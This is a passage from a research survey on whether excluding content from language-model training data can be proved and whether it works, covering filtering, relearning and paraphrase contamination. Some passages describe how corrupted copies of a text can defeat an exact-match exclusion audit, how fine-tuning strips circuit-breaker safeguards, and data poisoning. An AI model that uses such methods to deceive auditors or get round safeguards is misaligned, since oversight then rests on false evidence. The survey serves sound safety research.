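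The set-up made the inference easier than it would be in a filtered corpus. The instructions in every example described a GPS company that gives cities ID codes, so the model had been told that the codes stood for cities. The clues were also redundant. One distance places the hidden city on a ring around a known city, a second narrows it to two points on that ring, and a third usually settles which one is right. The model was trained on distances to about 500 known cities, so a censor could have deleted most of the examples and still left enough to identify the hidden city.

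The fame of the cities mattered most. Treutlein and colleagues chose large, well-known ones because the method failed on others. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. A model with clues to Varga's birthplace might similarly answer Budapest. Many of the facts developers want to exclude are obscure, so the 56% is probably too high for them.

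### Rules, coins and parity

The other four tasks hide mathematical values, which test whether the ability depends on geography.

| Task | Hidden value | What one training example shows | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The city behind a code name | One noisy distance or a direction | Names the city 56% of the time |
| Functions | A rule such as x − 1 | One input and its output | Writes correct definitions for most of the simple rules, but struggles with rules such as 3x + 2 |
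| Mixture of Functions | Two rules, out of five, that have no names | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | Identifies the pair more often than the baseline, but poorly |
| Coins | How strongly a coin favours heads or tails | One flip | Often knows which side a coin favours, but can't tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Parity Learning | The value, 0 or 1, of each of several variables | Whether the sum of a few variables is odd or even | Puts 80% probability on the right value |

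The coin task shows that a model can combine evidence from many training examples. Half of the fine-tuned models were trained on flips of coins with a bias of 0.7, and half on flips of coins with a bias of 0.8. Even an ideal statistician needs at least 122 flips to tell these apart with 90% confidence, and each training example showed only one. All the models preferred the answer 0.8, but those trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. The researchers used that difference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

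Success was inconsistent. In *Functions*, GPT-3.5 wrote the correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of identifying x + 5, often proposing x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. Rarity doesn't explain the failure, because in a separate run the model could define x + 883. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including chance, but have no firm explanation. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that fails to infer one fact will also fail to infer a similar one.

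The model did even worse when a conclusion required several inferred values. It beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one hidden function to the output of another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract the outputs of two hidden functions. Both gains are statistically significant but small for functions this simple.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents directly into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on *Locations*, *Coins* and *Parity Learning*. The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, because the researchers chose tasks suited to showing learning from training data, did not try to improve the prompts, and did not let the model write out its reasoning. But it suggests that the fine-tuned models learned the hidden values during training, since a model that merely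 recalled examples and combined them at answer time would probably have struggled too.

Treutlein and colleagues judged in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to show this ability where it mattered for safety, since that would take much more complex inferences. Fine-tuning also gave the models thousands of examples on one narrow subject, whereas in pretraining the clues to a fact lie among a vast amount of unrelated text. The researchers expected that this could make the inference harder in pretraining, but noted that the greater variety of data might help.

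### Recognizing a description from examples

Filters often remove examples of an unwanted behaviour but leave descriptions of it. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can connect the examples to the descriptions. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained.

Researchers invented three chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and always picks the wrong one, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 300 questions and answers that described these habits, and checked that none of the answers demonstrated them. Then they showed each model a conversation in which the assistant had behaved like one of the three chatbots, and asked the model for its name.

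GPT-4o recognized Pangolin, giving that name at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers. It had called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples, so the German answers strengthened an existing preference. It did not recognize Albatross, and it was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing vowel-heavy answers. GPT-4o mini recognized none of the three chatbots. The inference worked in one of the six combinations of model and chatbot, so the experiment is better evidence that the inference is possible than of how often it happens.

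Imran and colleagues' other experiment bears more directly on exclusion. They trained GPT-4o to use words that begin with vowels, in seven rounds of 50 examples each, with more vowel-heavy examples in every round. A control model that had not been trained on the descriptions of Axolotl needed all seven rounds before half of its words began with vowels, while the model that had been trained on them needed four. The descriptions had reduced the further training needed to give the model the target knowledge from 350 examples to 200. For GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

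### Does the ability grow with scale?

The evidence conflicts on whether out-of-context reasoning improves with model size, which matters to a developer who tests a small model before training a large one. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two. On three of those tasks, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage was in drawing the conclusion. Imran and colleagues conjecture that size explains the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They also cite earlier studies of the deductive form, in which a model combines facts stated in its training data. In those studies, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of weights doubled.

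Size may not be the cause in any of these comparisons between OpenAI models, because OpenAI does not publish how the models differ in architecture, training data or fine-tuning method.

*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports a more controlled test with the opposite result. It tested property induction, which means extending a property from some members of a category to others. For example, someone who learns that robins carry a certain enzyme expects sparrows to carry it too. The researchers continued pretraining two families of open models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion weights) and OLMo 2 (1 to 7 billion), on identical text built around a hidden taxonomy. Within each family, the larger models generalized less strongly than the smaller ones, but more pretraining beforehand made correct generalization easier.

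One possible explanation is that larger models, which can store more individual statements, have less need to find the pattern behind them. The largest model tested had 7 billion weights, and every model received the same amount of new text. In practice, developers usually give larger models more data as well, so the effects of model size and data in *Latent Taxonomies* would work against each other. Results from a small model therefore don't reliably limit what a larger one might infer, and the larger model is not necessarily better at inferring what a filter removed.

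### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on text from before a certain year provides a natural experiment on a much larger scale, because it excludes everything later, in every language and wording, and nobody has to decide where a topic ends. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call such systems "vintage" language models in *Introducing talkie*. They trained their own 13-billion-weight model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

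For events after 1930, the dataset comes close to meeting the inferential condition, under which reading the data leaves beliefs about a fact unchanged. Documents from 1930 can carry information about 1950 only to the extent that someone could have predicted 1950 from them. Levine and colleagues measured how well their model did this, using short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They calculated how surprising each description was to the model, meaning how low a probability the model gave it. According to the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, surprise rises after the cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

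This is what one would expect if the exclusion worked and the model could not predict much. However, surprise is a coarse measure. The model would assign a low probability to a sentence about a television broadcast or an astronaut partly because the words were rare or unknown in 1930, regardless of what it might have inferred about the event. Comparing it with a modern model helps, and according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers also released one with the same architecture and amount of training computation. If both models assign a low probability to the description of an event, the description is probably just unusual.

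The test also provides little evidence about discoveries, which matter more for exclusion than events do. An election result depends on what people do later, but a law of nature is already true, and published measurements may imply it. If a model named a later discovery, researchers would still need to check whether earlier writers had predicted it. Ernest Rutherford suggested in 1920 that atomic nuclei contain a neutral particle, twelve years before James Chadwick found the neutron. A model trained only on text from before 1931 could therefore describe such a particle by repeating Rutherford's suggestion, without inferring anything.

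Later text can also enter a date-limited model's training data if it is misdated. A 1960 reprint of a 1920 textbook may carry a new preface under the old date, and a single mislabelled encyclopedia could supply decades of later facts. Checking a committed dataset against a date rule would show that the recorded dates satisfy the rule, but not that they are correct.

Removed information can also enter a model during later stages of training. Talkie's developers were careful to build the question-and-answer pairs for the chat version from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals and encyclopedias. But they then used another language model as a judge to improve how the chat version follows instructions. If the judge is a modern model, its preferences carry information from after 1930 into the weights. Each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, and most of that probably concerns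 style, but training on many thousands of comparisons could still teach the model that some claims are more acceptable than others. An exclusion proof for the 260 billion pretraining tokens would not cover these later stages.

### Text that returns word for word

A model can still learn a deleted fact if other documents imply it. Recovering a whole passage seems much harder, since the model would have to produce every word in order. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this by deleting passages from a dataset and retraining from scratch.

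They first trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-weight model did this for 151,598 of these 50-token sequences. Next, they removed the memorized sequences from the data with filters of different strengths. The weakest deleted a passage only if it matched all 50 tokens of a memorized sequence, and stronger ones deleted any passage that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one. Finally, they trained a new model on each filtered dataset and repeated the test.

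| Length of shared run that triggers deletion | Tokens left in the dataset | Memorized sequences that the new model still completes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact match) | 99.95% | About 40% |
| 20 tokens | 99.38% | Between 1% and 40% |
| 10 tokens | 98.38% | Between 1% and 40% |
| 5 tokens | 69.05% | About 1% |

Under the exact filter, the new model reproduced about 60,000 sequences although none of them was in its training data. A correct proof that each one was absent would not have stopped the model from producing them. The proportion stayed fairly stable across model sizes. Only the 5-token filter nearly eliminated these completions, and it removed almost a third of the dataset.

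Most of the surviving text is far less impressive than one would expect from the numbers. It includes pages from a family-history website that repeat the same questions for each surname, references in a study guide's citation format, and a page on the moon's phase on a date in 2051. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for near copies of some randomly chosen surviving sequences and found one for each, which the filters had missed because of small differences. As the filters became stricter, the survivors shifted from meaningful text, such as famous quotations, to patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

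Liu and colleagues checked this shift by testing whether models trained on entirely different text completed the same sequences. GPT-2 XL, an older public model, and a model the researchers had trained on separate data both completed a larger share of the remaining sequences when the filter was strict. This suggests that any competent model could predict those sequences. The researchers found no case of what they call "creative generalization", meaning text that the model produced without near copies or an obvious pattern to go on.

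Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with the exact filter on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. They took 1,000 sequences that the original model had memorized, replaced every training passage that contained one of them, and trained a new model on 210 billion tokens, with nine other experiments in the same training run. The new model still completed 74.4% of the sequences according to the main text, and "above 60%" according to the supplement. Both figures exceed the 40% that Liu and colleagues found, probably in part because many of the memorized passages were software licences and website boilerplate, which exist in numerous slightly different versions. The result confirms that exact matching is a weak filter, but Bordt and Pawelczyk did not try the stricter filters, so they did not replicate the other three rows of the table.

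These survivors got through by accident. Liu and colleagues also showed how somebody could arrange such a result on purpose. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, such as an excerpt from a *New York Times* article, that the models could not have seen or were extremely unlikely to have seen. From each text they made up to 2,000 damaged copies, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original, and fine-tuned open models on the copies. Three kinds of damage gave different results:

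- Short chunks of the text, padded with random tokens, mostly failed to teach the models the original.
- Copies with random tokens in place of some of the real ones worked extremely well. Even a model with 500 million weights could recite the text after training on copies in which half of the tokens were random.
- Copies with the capitalization of letters flipped at random generally worked too, because a change of case changes the tokens.

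Larger models recovered the original more often from the same copies. Liu and Sharma's rolling hash matches only exact runs of tokens, so it would not detect the original in copies with every second token replaced. A dishonest developer could therefore train on a book or on the answers to a test and still pass an exact-match check. The committed dataset would contain a lot of very odd text, though, which an auditor might notice if they could read the data or query it with looser matching.

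### What a model can rebuild

A removed fact is easiest to reconstruct when it follows a regular pattern or when the remaining corpus contains many more clues than needed to infer it. In both cases, the remaining documents leave little uncertainty about the fact. The evidence for reconstruction is much stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others.

| Target knowledge | Can a model rebuild it? | Basis |
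|---|---|---|
| Templates, lists and text with near copies | Often, word for word | Direct tests with retrained models, by Liu and colleagues and Bordt and Pawelczyk |
| A well-known answer that thousands of clues support | Often | Fine-tuning tests by Treutlein and colleagues, which did not cover pretraining |
| An obscure answer with a famous rival | Often not, because the model picks the rival | A few observations by Treutlein and colleagues, such as Ankara |
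| An arbitrary detail that the remaining data does not reflect | No, except by luck | Mathematics |
| A long procedure | Probably not reliably | Extrapolation from weak results on much simpler tasks |
| Tacit skill | Probably not from text alone | Argument only |

The strongest argument that a model cannot work out a removed fact is the mathematical one, because it rests on the data-processing inequality. If nothing in the dataset depends on a random ten-digit number, any model trained on that dataset has one chance in ten billion of guessing the number. A telephone number is also arbitrary, but a model could still learn it after one directory is removed if two others list it.

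It is harder to assess whether a model can work out a long procedure than a single fact. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, and a model infers each one with the 56% success rate that GPT-3.5 had for famous cities. If the steps were independent, the model would get all of them right about once in 110,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed about a third of the time. Real steps are not independent, since a person who knows the first ten can often guess the eleventh, and someone with relevant training could correct a few errors. The calculation shows only that an improvement in single inferences can produce a much larger improvement in whole procedures, so a test on isolated facts may be a poor guide to whether a model can work out a procedure.

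Tacit skill is practical ability that people acquire by doing, such as recognizing by feel that a joint is tight enough. They may never have written it down in full. If so, filtering the training data removes little of it, and an exclusion proof should not be credited when a model lacks the skill, because an unfiltered model would have lacked it too.

Most of these tests also required the model to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning or checking its work, so the failures don't show that a model that can reason at length would fail too. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had years to calculate, discuss and correct themselves before they reached a workable design. A deployed model that reasons at length is closer to their position than GPT-3.5 was when it had to name a city in a single reply.

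## How much do models trained on filtered data still know?

Residual knowledge is target knowledge that a model shows despite being trained on filtered data. To measure it, researchers train one model on a filtered corpus and an otherwise identical model, the unfiltered twin, on the whole corpus. They give both models the same closed-book tests, which supply no passage containing the answer, and compare the scores with each other and with the score expected from guessing.

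Researchers also measure how much more training data and compute a filtered model needs to gain the target knowledge. Anyone can train a model further once its weights are published. A filtered model that scores no better than guessing therefore offers little protection if a few hundred pages of text are enough for it to match an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

### French from English documents

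In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which contained a few words of French, for example where an English speaker quoted a French phrase. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that these fragments were enough for users to elicit basic French from the model with suitable prompts. Even if a developer had proved that every document in the dataset was in English, the model would still have known some French.

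The same thing can happen with any subject when a filter keeps or deletes whole documents. Rathi and Radford, who targeted medical knowledge, found that only about 23% of the documents in a large collection of educational web pages contained no medical tokens. A food article may mention salmonella, and a news report may describe a disease in two sentences. Keeping such pages leaves medical fragments in the training data, but deleting them all would remove most of the collection.

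### A 6.9-billion-weight model and its twin

The largest published comparison of models trained on filtered and unfiltered data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether filtering could protect models with public weights. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific text and exercises. The researchers repeated a little of the filtered data so that every model received the same amount of training.

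O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data to limit what models know about biological threats. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark whose questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge but are not hazardous themselves. To build the filter, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on biological threats, and kept 6,178 of the terms. The strong filter deletes any document that contains at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the last. In a milder version, a small classifier reviews the documents flagged in the last stage and restores those it judges harmless, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents are removed. A third version uses the classifier in both stages.

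| Filter | Multiple choice | Each answer scored separately | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered twin) | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | – |

The two WMDP-Bio columns use the same source questions, each with four possible answers. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists all four answers. In the other version, often called cloze, the researchers run the model once for each answer, calculate the probability it assigns to that answer after the question, adjust for the answer's length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the cloze version. They did about as well as their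 unfiltered twin on general benchmarks, so the filter did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

The keyword rule suits exclusion proofs because anybody can apply it. A developer who published the list could commit to the dataset and prove that no document in it contains two of the terms. But this would only prove that the developer had followed the rule, and O'Brien and colleagues' measurements give little information about what the rule misses. The keyword list caught 98% of the documents with target knowledge in test data made up of research papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages. However, the web pages came from documents that the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them, and the test would have left out a page that explained the same facts in ordinary words.

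In the same test, only 44% of the documents the list flagged contained target knowledge. A developer who wants a model to be good at biology would probably want to keep the harmless 56%, even if they are a small part of the corpus of 410 million documents.

### What the scores measure

The multiple-choice scores suggest that the filtered models kept about half of their unfiltered twin's advantage over guessing. Part of that remaining advantage is probably test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues found that a test-taker with no knowledge of biology could score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer. The filtered models scored about 40% on the same full set of questions.

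They also gave the answer choices, without the questions, to three other language models, which picked the right one 50–55% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues then removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly, and the table's multiple-choice column covers the remaining 868. Their answer choices still contain clues. Based on the published percentages, the best of the three models would get about 34% of these questions right from the choices alone, which is close to the filtered models' scores. That model is ten times larger than the filtered ones and may have recognized true statements among the choices, so its score doesn't prove that the filtered models knew nothing. But a score of 35% on this test is only weak evidence that they knew something.

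An experiment with false information supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the research papers with errors, then added the rewritten papers to the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' benchmark scores, although the researchers had expected it to lower them further. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

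Filtered models might also score badly because the filter removed exercises, leaving the models unfamiliar with the test format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained one filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart on about 99,000 general multiple-choice questions. Both gained roughly two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them remained.

The near-chance scores on the other test show that the filtered models lack most of the knowledge it covers, but not that they lack any particular fact. With 1,076 questions, pure guessing gives a score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of cases, and a model that knew 30 of the answers and guessed the others would average 27%. The unfiltered twin beat guessing by only 11 points, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped improving the training set-up once the twin passed 50% on the full multiple-choice benchmark. These results therefore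 don't show how much knowledge a filter would remove from a model that would otherwise have mastered the subject.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models of 1.7 billion weights from an earlier project, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. Examples in the prompt led the filtered model into harmful answers more easily than the unfiltered one, and the filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt with fine-tuning. They suggest that explaining a laboratory method takes precise information found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude from almost any text.

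### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tested whether a finer filter would leave less residual knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and tried to keep out medicine while preserving biology. They used medicine, a harmless subject, because models this small would not have learned enough about a dangerous one for a filter to make a measurable difference.

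Rathi and Radford's classifier judges each token in context, so it can mark "virus" as medical in an article about influenza but not in one about computers. They tried two ways of excluding the marked tokens. With loss masking, the tokens stay in the text, but the training program ignores the model's errors in predicting them. With removal, the program also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never processes them. For comparison, they trained models on data with whole documents deleted.

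They report the results as a compute slowdown. They first train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot each one's loss on medical text against the computing power used in training. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line, so the loss falls roughly as a power of compute:

L ∝ C^−α.

They then take a filtered model trained with compute C, measure its loss on medical text, and use the line to find the compute C′ that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is C/C′. For models with 1.8 billion weights, it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal.

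Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. Converting the ratios to model sizes on that basis, the 1.8-billion-weight model trained on filtered documents predicted medical text about as well as a 330-million-weight model trained on unfiltered data. With token removal, the equivalent model trained on unfiltered data would have about 22 million weights.

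The smallest model in the series had 61 million weights, so the figure of 7,000 appears to come from extending the trend line to models smaller than that. The exact figure is therefore less reliable than the finding that the two methods differ greatly. Token filtering also directly raises the loss on medical text, because training never rewards the model for predicting medical tokens, so a high loss may overstate how much medical knowledge the model lacks.

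For this reason, Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models on questions. After some training on the multiple-choice format, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects far from medicine. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. Another language model graded written answers to common health questions and rated those from the token-filtered models at least ten times lower for correctness than those from the unfiltered model. Document filtering did less damage, but one document-filtered model still attributed the difference between a cold and Covid to the temperature outside, with Covid occurring in milder weather.

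The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal states, and it separated medical tokens from others almost as well for the filtered models as for the unfiltered one. It did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease for the models trained with token filtering. A model can therefore recognize that a question is medical without knowing the answer. That may help developers, because the models trained with tokens removed also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model.

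Rathi and Radford cite *Deep Ignorance* and a 2025 post by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that filtering whole documents can strongly reduce a model's knowledge related to weapons. Their own results suggest that a developer could reduce it much further if the filter runs from the start. When they began only after 40% of training, filtering was about ten times less effective. This matters for exclusion proofs that cover only the later part of a run, because the model may already have learned most of the target knowledge.

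### What gets past the filter

Every filter makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and the labels themselves contained errors. To test the effect of such errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained new models on the resulting data. A small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective, and further increases did less additional harm.

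A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by deleting any text that looks even slightly suspicious. In Rathi and Radford's tests with models of up to 521 million weights, this removed more medical knowledge but also reduced general ability. They argue that larger models could learn enough from the remaining text to make up the loss.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 64 million weights on simple stories in English and Spanish. They tried to exclude the Spanish and controlled exactly how much of it the filter missed. Even when the filter missed only a small percentage of the Spanish stories, the model became much better at predicting Spanish, similar to how GPT-2 learned some French despite filtering.

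Their alternative, gradient masking, keeps the target documents in the training data but reserves a small part of the network for them, such as one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 other units. Training changes only the reserved weights when a document is labelled "Spanish" and switches the reserved part off when a document is labelled "English". After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of what the model learned from the target documents.

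The method also works when many Spanish stories have no label. Once the reserved part of the network starts to specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes the weights there, so deleting that part also removes most of what the model learned from it. In one test, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but ended up only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. With a plain filter, the model would have kept what it learned from all 144 million.

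Shilov and colleagues then trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Gradient masking removed more biology than filtering did for any given level of general ability, but used about 5% more compute. A developer who uses it cannot give an exclusion proof for the biology articles, because they are in the training data. The outsider would instead have to check a claim about the training program, that the masking and the final deletion of weights took place as described.

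### How much training brings the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could reacquire the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the research papers behind WMDP-Bio, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than ordinarily trained models that had then been given circuit breakers, a leading safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to undo the circuit breakers, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning had usually been enough to undo such safeguards.

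O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be scarcer, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker who already had suitable data would avoid that cost.

Two other studies measured how many tokens a filtered model needs to match the loss of an otherwise identical unfiltered model on the target subject. Their results differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

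| Study | Size of model | Data that the filter removed | Text used to measure recovery | Tokens needed to match the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology articles in Wikipedia | Wikipedia articles on biology | 85 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | Wikipedia articles on biology | 92 million |
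| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | The 20% of tokens in the most medical web pages | Biomedical papers from PubMed | 0.1 million |

The last row comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), and its 0.1 million tokens are about the length of a novel. The difference from the Wikipedia results probably has more to do with the score the filtered model had to match than with the models. In the Wikipedia tests, the unfiltered twin had trained on exactly the kind of biology articles used to measure recovery, so the filtered model had to learn almost as much biology as the twin had. The 85 million tokens it needed equal about three-fifths of all the biology in the original corpus. In the *DETER* tests, both models had trained on web pages and neither had trained specifically on PubMed, so much of the filtered model's quick improvement may have come from learning how research papers are written,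 which the twin had no chance to learn.

A filtered model may need little training to relearn medicine by this measure, but that does not mean it could practise medicine after reading one novel's worth of papers. Developers should therefore specify the test before reporting how much training a model needs to relearn a subject. Measuring how well a model answers the questions a misuser would ask would be more informative than measuring its loss on a type of document, but it would require models large enough to answer them.

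Glarou and Jaggi also tried to increase the number of tokens a filtered model needs to catch up. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the filtered corpus, they took one reverse step, which made the model worse at predicting some of the documents the filter had removed. At 1.03 billion weights, the model needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to match its twin, over 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Removing tokens without these reverse steps only doubled the number needed. Rathi and Radford's tests, at 1.8 billion weights, imply a larger benefit from token removal, since it required almost nine times as many tokens as document filtering did.

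The reverse steps create the same problem for exclusion proofs as gradient masking does. The documents with the most medical content go into the training batches, even if only as negative examples, so the kind of training record Liu and Sharma propose would contain their hashes. A developer might have to choose between a model that is harder to retrain and a simple proof that the documents were never used. Even the stronger method leaves only a modest barrier to retraining, since the 2.09 million tokens amount to about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

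### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from filtering grew with model size, whether they filtered documents or tokens. This is the main evidence that filtering works better at scale. But the slowdown only compares a filtered model with an unfiltered counterpart, and a developer worried about misuse needs to know what the filtered model can do.

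A filtered model trained with compute C and slowed by a factor of s knows about as much of the target subject as an unfiltered model trained with C/s. Its knowledge stays constant as C increases only if s grows as fast as C. Suppose the slowdown for document filtering remained at 30 while a developer used 1,000 times as much compute as Rathi and Radford did for their largest model. The new model would match an unfiltered one trained with about 33 times their compute, which would know far more medicine than any model in their study. In their smaller-scale experiments, filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, although more slowly than unfiltered ones.

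The results on relearning are even less encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model with 113 million weights needed about 0.13 million tokens to catch up, and the one with 1.03 billion weights needed about 0.10 million, although it had trained on nine times as much text. With the reverse steps, the number of tokens needed rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million over the same range of model sizes. That approach may therefore scale well where plain filtering does not, but Glarou and Jaggi caution that their largest model is small and that they pretrained only one model for each setting.

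Filtering could also become less effective for larger models, because they train on more data and so see more missed passages. A filter that misses 2% of 10,000 relevant documents leaves 200, and with 100 times as much data it would leave 20,000. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. It found that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow. If learning a fact works in a similar way, larger models will need more accurate filters. The comparison is loose, because poisoned documents are designed to have an effect and stray medical sentences are not. Still, Rathi and Radford themselves raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to some size and then less effective, because a very capable model learns from the few passages that slip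 through.

Better inference could have the same effect, although the experiments on out-of-context reasoning conflict on whether inference improves with model size. Labelling may also get harder. Rathi and Radford took their training labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to label its data, and a weaker one may fail to flag a passage that would help the new model.

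The experiments used models much smaller than those for which these disagreements would matter. The largest had 6.9 billion weights, and none came close to the ability of the leading models of their time. None was trained to reason at length before answering, so the results don't show whether a filtered model could work out a missing fact in several steps. The tests measured loss, answers to exam questions and short answers about health, but none required a filtered model to plan or carry out a long procedure. All of the web data was in English, so it is also unknown how much of the target knowledge a model would learn from other languages if the keyword list covered only one. Several developers of leading models say they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

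## Can excluded content return through paraphrases, synthetic data or another model?

A developer can delete every copy of a document and still train on its contents, because other people and other models have reworded, summarized or quoted it. For example, a developer might exclude the biography of Ilona Varga and prove the exclusion with Liu and Sharma's rolling hash, which finds any run of 32 tokens that the biography shares with the training data. The table lists four ways the contents could still reach the new model, here called the student.

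| Route | What the proof shows | What the student can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Another website carries a paraphrase or translation | No match | Nearly everything that the paraphrase keeps |
| A permitted document quotes or summarizes the biography | A match if the quotation has at least 32 tokens, otherwise none | The quoted or summarized facts |
| A model trained on the biography writes synthetic text for the student | No match, unless the model recites a passage | Whatever the model wrote, including facts that it inferred |
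| The student learns to imitate such a model (distillation) | No match | Anything from almost nothing to most of what the model knows |

### Reworded test questions

Developers ran into the problem of paraphrases when they tried to keep test questions out of training data, mostly by searching for shared runs of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper counted a match of 13 consecutive words as contamination, and its GPT-4 report counted a match of 50 characters. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether rewordings would get past such searches. A strong language model reworded each test question and tried again whenever a program found an overlap with the original.

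Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models on the reworded questions. The version with 13 billion weights rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and answer options raised the MMLU score to 80.9%. Translation reduced the gain more in programming. A coding model of the same size rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on the HumanEval test after training on reworded Python solutions, but only to 48.2% after training on the same solutions in C.

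The models trained on little besides the reworded test questions, and went through the MMLU ones 16 times. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn the answers from rewordings, but not that they would learn them from a single paraphrase among trillions of tokens. Yang and colleagues also searched real datasets, using a detector that picks out the training passages most similar to a test question and asks a model such as GPT-4 whether each one restates it. They found between 8% and 18% of HumanEval in two large pretraining datasets. A smaller dataset written by GPT-3.5 contained rewordings of 12.8% of the test, which nobody had deliberately included.

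As with O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list, a developer could prove that a detector of this kind flagged nothing in the dataset, but the proof would not rule out content that the detector missed.

### How much training text models now write

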